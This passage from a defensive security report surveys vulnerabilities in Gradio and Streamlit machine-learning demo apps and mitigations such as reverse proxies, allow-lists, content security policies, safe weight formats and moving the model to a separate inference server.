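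Corgea's *Gradio Allows Unauthorized File Copy via Path Manipulation* covers a third path flaw from 2025. Gradio's flagging feature, which lets visitors mark a result for the developer's attention, also let strangers copy any file the app could read. They couldn't open the copies but could fill the disk with them.

Gradio seems safer than before the audit. Several older flaws worked against almost any app that accepted uploads, whereas most later ones work only under certain conditions, such as when the app runs on Windows, uses a stranger's Space, or has a sign-in button and runs outside Spaces. Part of the improvement may only be apparent, because huntr no longer pays for reports about Gradio and fewer people may be looking for flaws.

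### Keeping attackers away from known flaws

Upgrading to a version that fixes a published flaw stops attacks that use it, and on Spaces the developer only has to change a version number in a settings file. But upgrades can also break apps, which gives developers a reason to put them off. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to publish files which are not in gradio's folder*, someone wanted to share files over a local network, and another user replied that this "generally takes a lot of effort" in Gradio since version 5 because of its stricter rules. Upgrading Gradio also doesn't fix the developer's own mistakes, such as an unsafe ffmpeg command.

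A login keeps strangers out if it covers every address that a program can call, not just the page. Gradio's login has not always done this, as the Windows path flaw in MITRE's *Gradio has Absolute Path Traversal on Windows with Python 3.13+* (2026) showed. A reverse proxy is more dependable. This server receives every request first and passes on only those it accepts, so it can require a login even for addresses that the framework left unprotected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27167* recommends a firewall or reverse proxy to keep outsiders away from the simulated login.

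Streamlit apps can need the same protection. In the Streamlit forum thread *DAST reports multiple information disclosure issues from Streamlit internal endpoints*, a developer reported the results of an automated scan of a company app. The server revealed its software version and some file paths, and it did not check which site had opened a WebSocket connection. A reply recommended a reverse proxy and explained that developers can add their own security headers from Streamlit 1.53. Adding the headers takes about a dozen lines of code, but the developer has to know that they are missing.

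The proxy also needs care, because a mistake in nginx let the auditors take over Gradio's sharing server. A login does not stop an attacker who has an account or who sends requests through a logged-in visitor's browser.

### Limiting what the server reads and contacts

A path traversal attack succeeds when the server opens a file it should not. According to Gradio's security guide, an app serves a file named by the developer's function only if the file is in the temporary folder, the folder the app was started from, or a folder on the `allowed_paths` list. Gradio therefore advises developers to keep that list short and to start the app from its own folder. However, this puts any private weights kept next to the app's code in a permitted folder, so developers should store them elsewhere.

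Gradio also has a `blocked_paths` list, but the two bypasses from 2025 show why a list of forbidden files is weaker than a list of permitted ones. Operating system permissions are stronger than either. If the demo runs under its own user account with minimal access, the operating system blocks access to other files even when Gradio's check fails. These permissions can't protect weights that the demo itself has to read.

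Whoever runs the machine can also change some of these rules without editing the code. Gradio's *Environment Variables* lists a setting for permitted paths and another, `GRADIO_SHARE`, for share links. This may help administrators, but a leftover setting could also open a share link even if nothing in the script enables one.

In an SSRF attack, the server connects to an address the attacker chose. The most reliable defence is to check the address at the moment of connection, after the server has looked up the name, and again after every redirect. MLflow adopted this check in the version that fixed the flaw SecurityWeek reported on in August 2026. In Gradio, it would have stopped the malicious-Space attack even though the internal address was on the proxy's list. Blocking every internal address would also cut a demo off from its own inference server, so the check should apply to addresses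 that come from visitors or other Spaces, not to those the developer has set.

A firewall outside the app can limit the app's outgoing connections, which helps when the app's own check fails. Red Hat recommended this against the malicious-Space attack. For the Streamlit flaw that leaks Windows credentials, the firewall would have to block the Windows file-sharing port, which GitLab gives as 445. Snowflake requires administrators of its hosted Streamlit apps to list the outside services an app may contact.

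Limiting outbound connections also makes it harder to send stolen data away, but it doesn't help if the app returns the data in its normal reply, as with a file-reading flaw. The limits are easiest to apply to a demo that needs few of these connections. If the photo app accepts only uploads and not web addresses, its developer can block almost all outbound connections.

### Limiting what the browser runs

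XSS through an uploaded file works only if the browser opens the file as a page. *Security Considerations*, in the documentation for the general-purpose Python web framework Flask, tells developers to send uploaded HTML with a header that marks it as an attachment, so that the browser saves the file instead of displaying it. The photo app can still show visitors their pictures, because browsers ignore this header when a page loads an image.

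The app can also serve uploads from a separate origin. A script in an uploaded file may still run, but it can't read the demo's page or act in the demo as the logged-in visitor.

A content security policy is a header that limits where the browser can load a page's scripts and other content from. It can stop an injected script from running even if an attacker gets HTML into the page. Snowflake puts a fixed policy on every Streamlit app it hosts. The policy blocks scripts and styles from other domains, and the company says most add-ons that depend on external scripts won't work as a result.

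Snowflake's policy allows images and fonts from any HTTPS address, so an attacker who can insert HTML could still add a misleading picture. A policy that allows scripts from the app's own address may also let an uploaded JavaScript file run, which is another reason to keep uploads on a separate origin.

### Tokens, model files and sandboxes

A stolen token, such as one taken through the simulated login, does less damage if it can read only one model.

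Streamlit's *Security reminders* advises developers to keep passwords and keys in environment variables or Streamlit's secrets feature rather than in their code. This prevents leaks through public source code, but not through a flaw that lets an attacker read the environment variables. After the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommended that users replace their tokens as a precaution. Replacing tokens regularly also limits how long a thief can use a stolen one if nobody notices the theft.

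By default, a Streamlit app on Snowflake runs its database queries with the owner's rights, so an injection flaw could expose data the visitor isn't allowed to see. Some apps can use the visitor's rights instead, and an attacker who injects a query then gets little that their own account couldn't already read.

A weight format that holds only numbers, such as Hugging Face's safetensors, prevents a weight file from running code when it is loaded. It doesn't protect against code that the library fetches separately from the model's repository. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that flaws in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month, allowed a malicious repository to run code even though the developer had not agreed to custom code.

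Diffusers was vulnerable because it checked for custom code and loaded it at different times. One attack required the repository's owner to change a configuration file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. MLflow's fix for web addresses followed the same principle.

The related flaw in Transformers lets the library save a custom file before the developer has agreed to run it. It had no patch when CERT/CC described it in September 2026. CERT/CC warned that loading a trusted model later might run the leftover file, and advised users to clear the folder where the library keeps such files. Using safe weights also doesn't remove pickle from a Streamlit app, because Streamlit's caching command uses pickle to store results.

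Giving each visitor a separate sandbox stops an attacker who runs code from reaching other people's uploads. This is expensive if every sandbox has to load its own copy of the model, because these apps commonly contain tens of gigabytes of weights, according to Gu and colleagues. Visitors can get the same separation by paying to run a private copy of a Space. A developer can also sandbox only the risky preparation steps, such as trimming a video, and leave the model outside.

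### Moving the model to its own server

Suppose the photo app uses private weights, which sit in the demo's process together with the Hugging Face token that fetched them. The developer could split the app like this:

1. The demo keeps the web page and turns each photo into pixels. It has no weights and no Hugging Face token, only a key for calling the inference server.
2. The inference server loads the weights from its own storage when it starts. It accepts connections only from the demo and can't connect to the internet.
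3. Each request contains the key, a width, a height and the pixel values. The server refuses a width or height above 4,096, or pixel data that isn't exactly width × height × 3 bytes long.
4. The server runs the model and returns the pixels of the cut-out.
5. The demo turns these into an image and displays it.

The largest permitted request holds about 50 MB of pixels. The server treats every byte as a colour value, so an attacker can't use the request to pass in a file path, a web address or the name of another model.

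Gu and colleagues recommend something similar and point to Replicate, which processes visitors' inputs before passing them to an app. But they also found command injection in apps on Replicate. Those apps accepted text, which can contain a shell command even if the platform checks the input's type. Typed inputs help most when the type is narrow, such as a number within a range or a choice from a short list. A chatbot's inference server has to accept free text. It can limit the length, but it must never pass the text to a shell.

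| Attack on the demo | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Read any file | The attacker gets the weights, the token and visitors' uploads | The attacker gets the key and visitors' uploads |
| GET-only SSRF | Internal services may answer | The inference server refuses requests without the key, but other services may answer |
| Run commands, for example through a malicious photo | The attacker gets the weights and token and controls the results | The attacker gets the key and controls the results |
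| XSS | The script acts with the visitor's permissions | No change |

The inference server never opens the visitor's file, so a photo that exploits a flaw in the image decoder compromises only the demo. The demo is now small and doesn't need a GPU, which makes it much cheaper to give each visitor a separate sandbox.

The split doesn't prevent XSS, which happens in the browser after the model has finished. It doesn't prevent tampering either, because the demo still builds the page that visitors see.

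An attacker who steals the demo's key and can run commands on the demo can use the model at the owner's expense, and with enough answers could train an imitation of it. The inference server can limit requests per hour, but it can't easily distinguish the attacker's requests from visitors', because both come from the demo with the same key. The developer should attach the key only in the function that calls the model. If the demo's general download code added the key automatically, an SSRF attack could use it.

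The split protects little when the model's weights are public, and it requires running a second server. It makes sense when the weights are private or when the demo would otherwise need an access token with broad permissions.

### Who should do the work

Framework developers can protect the most people with one change, including those who, as Trail of Bits noted, can't be expected to configure security themselves. Some frameworks do more than Gradio. For example, the Python framework Mesop sets a strict content security policy itself and removes active content such as JavaScript from Markdown, according to its *Web Security* documentation. Such a policy is harder to add to Gradio because its developers have to support many existing apps and the websites that embed them.

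How quickly a flaw is fixed also depends on the framework's developers. Tenable reported the simulated login flaw to Gradio's maintainers on 11 February 2026, and a week later the maintainers said that version 6.6.0 had fixed it.

People disagree about how much of an app's security the framework is responsible for. In the dispute over its upload box, Streamlit left the safe handling of files to developers. Aviv and colleagues, who reported the upload gap, say much of the work also falls to customers, who have to configure network restrictions, file permissions and access controls on their own cloud machines.

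Snowflake, which owns Streamlit, divides responsibility for security three ways on its hosted service. Snowflake provides the platform, login and encryption; administrators set roles and policies; and developers write secure code and look after secrets. The service includes a content security policy and limits on outbound traffic, which developers who run the open-source version on a rented machine have to set up themselves. Streamlit Community Cloud falls between the two, providing HTTPS for every app and a private network behind firewalls.

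A hosting platform can fix problems that developers cannot, such as the reuse of a deleted Space's address or a token that still works after its account is deleted. It can also mask secrets in logs, as GitHub does for its automated jobs. When Gu and colleagues tested this, Hugging Face masked only its own tokens, so a developer's OpenAI key would have appeared in full.

Scanning is a less decisive defence. Hugging Face already checks source code for secrets, yet Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different secrets in the code of 3,209 of its apps. Most of the injection flaws their own tool flagged were false alarms, so blocking every flagged app would block many safe ones. Warning developers, which Gu and colleagues also suggest, would do less harm.

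Forced updates have a similar drawback, because a platform could move every Space to the latest Gradio but can't tell whether each app would still work. A firewall rule avoids that problem, but it only works until attackers find a way around it. For abandoned apps that hold secrets, it may be better to warn the owner and then pause the app, which cuts off attackers and loses little if nobody uses it.

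Only the developer knows what a function is meant to do and therefore, for example, that a particular text box should hold the start time of a video. Gradio passes a visitor's text on unchanged because any text may be valid in a chatbot. Documentation could do more to help developers. Gradio's guide includes a warning against returning a visitor's text to a component that serves files. Streamlit's *Security reminders* covers only secrets and pickle, so a developer who follows all of it could still write code that puts a visitor's text into a shell command.

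Gu and colleagues also advise visitors to inspect an app's source code before entering sensitive data. This is realistic for a programmer, but not for a doctor who wants to upload an X-ray.

When a demo runs on a laptop with a share link, there is no hosting platform, so the developer has to do the platform's work as well, often without realising it. Running the app in a container without personal files or saved tokens limits what a stranger can reach. Closing the link after the demonstration is easy and stops strangers from using it to get in.
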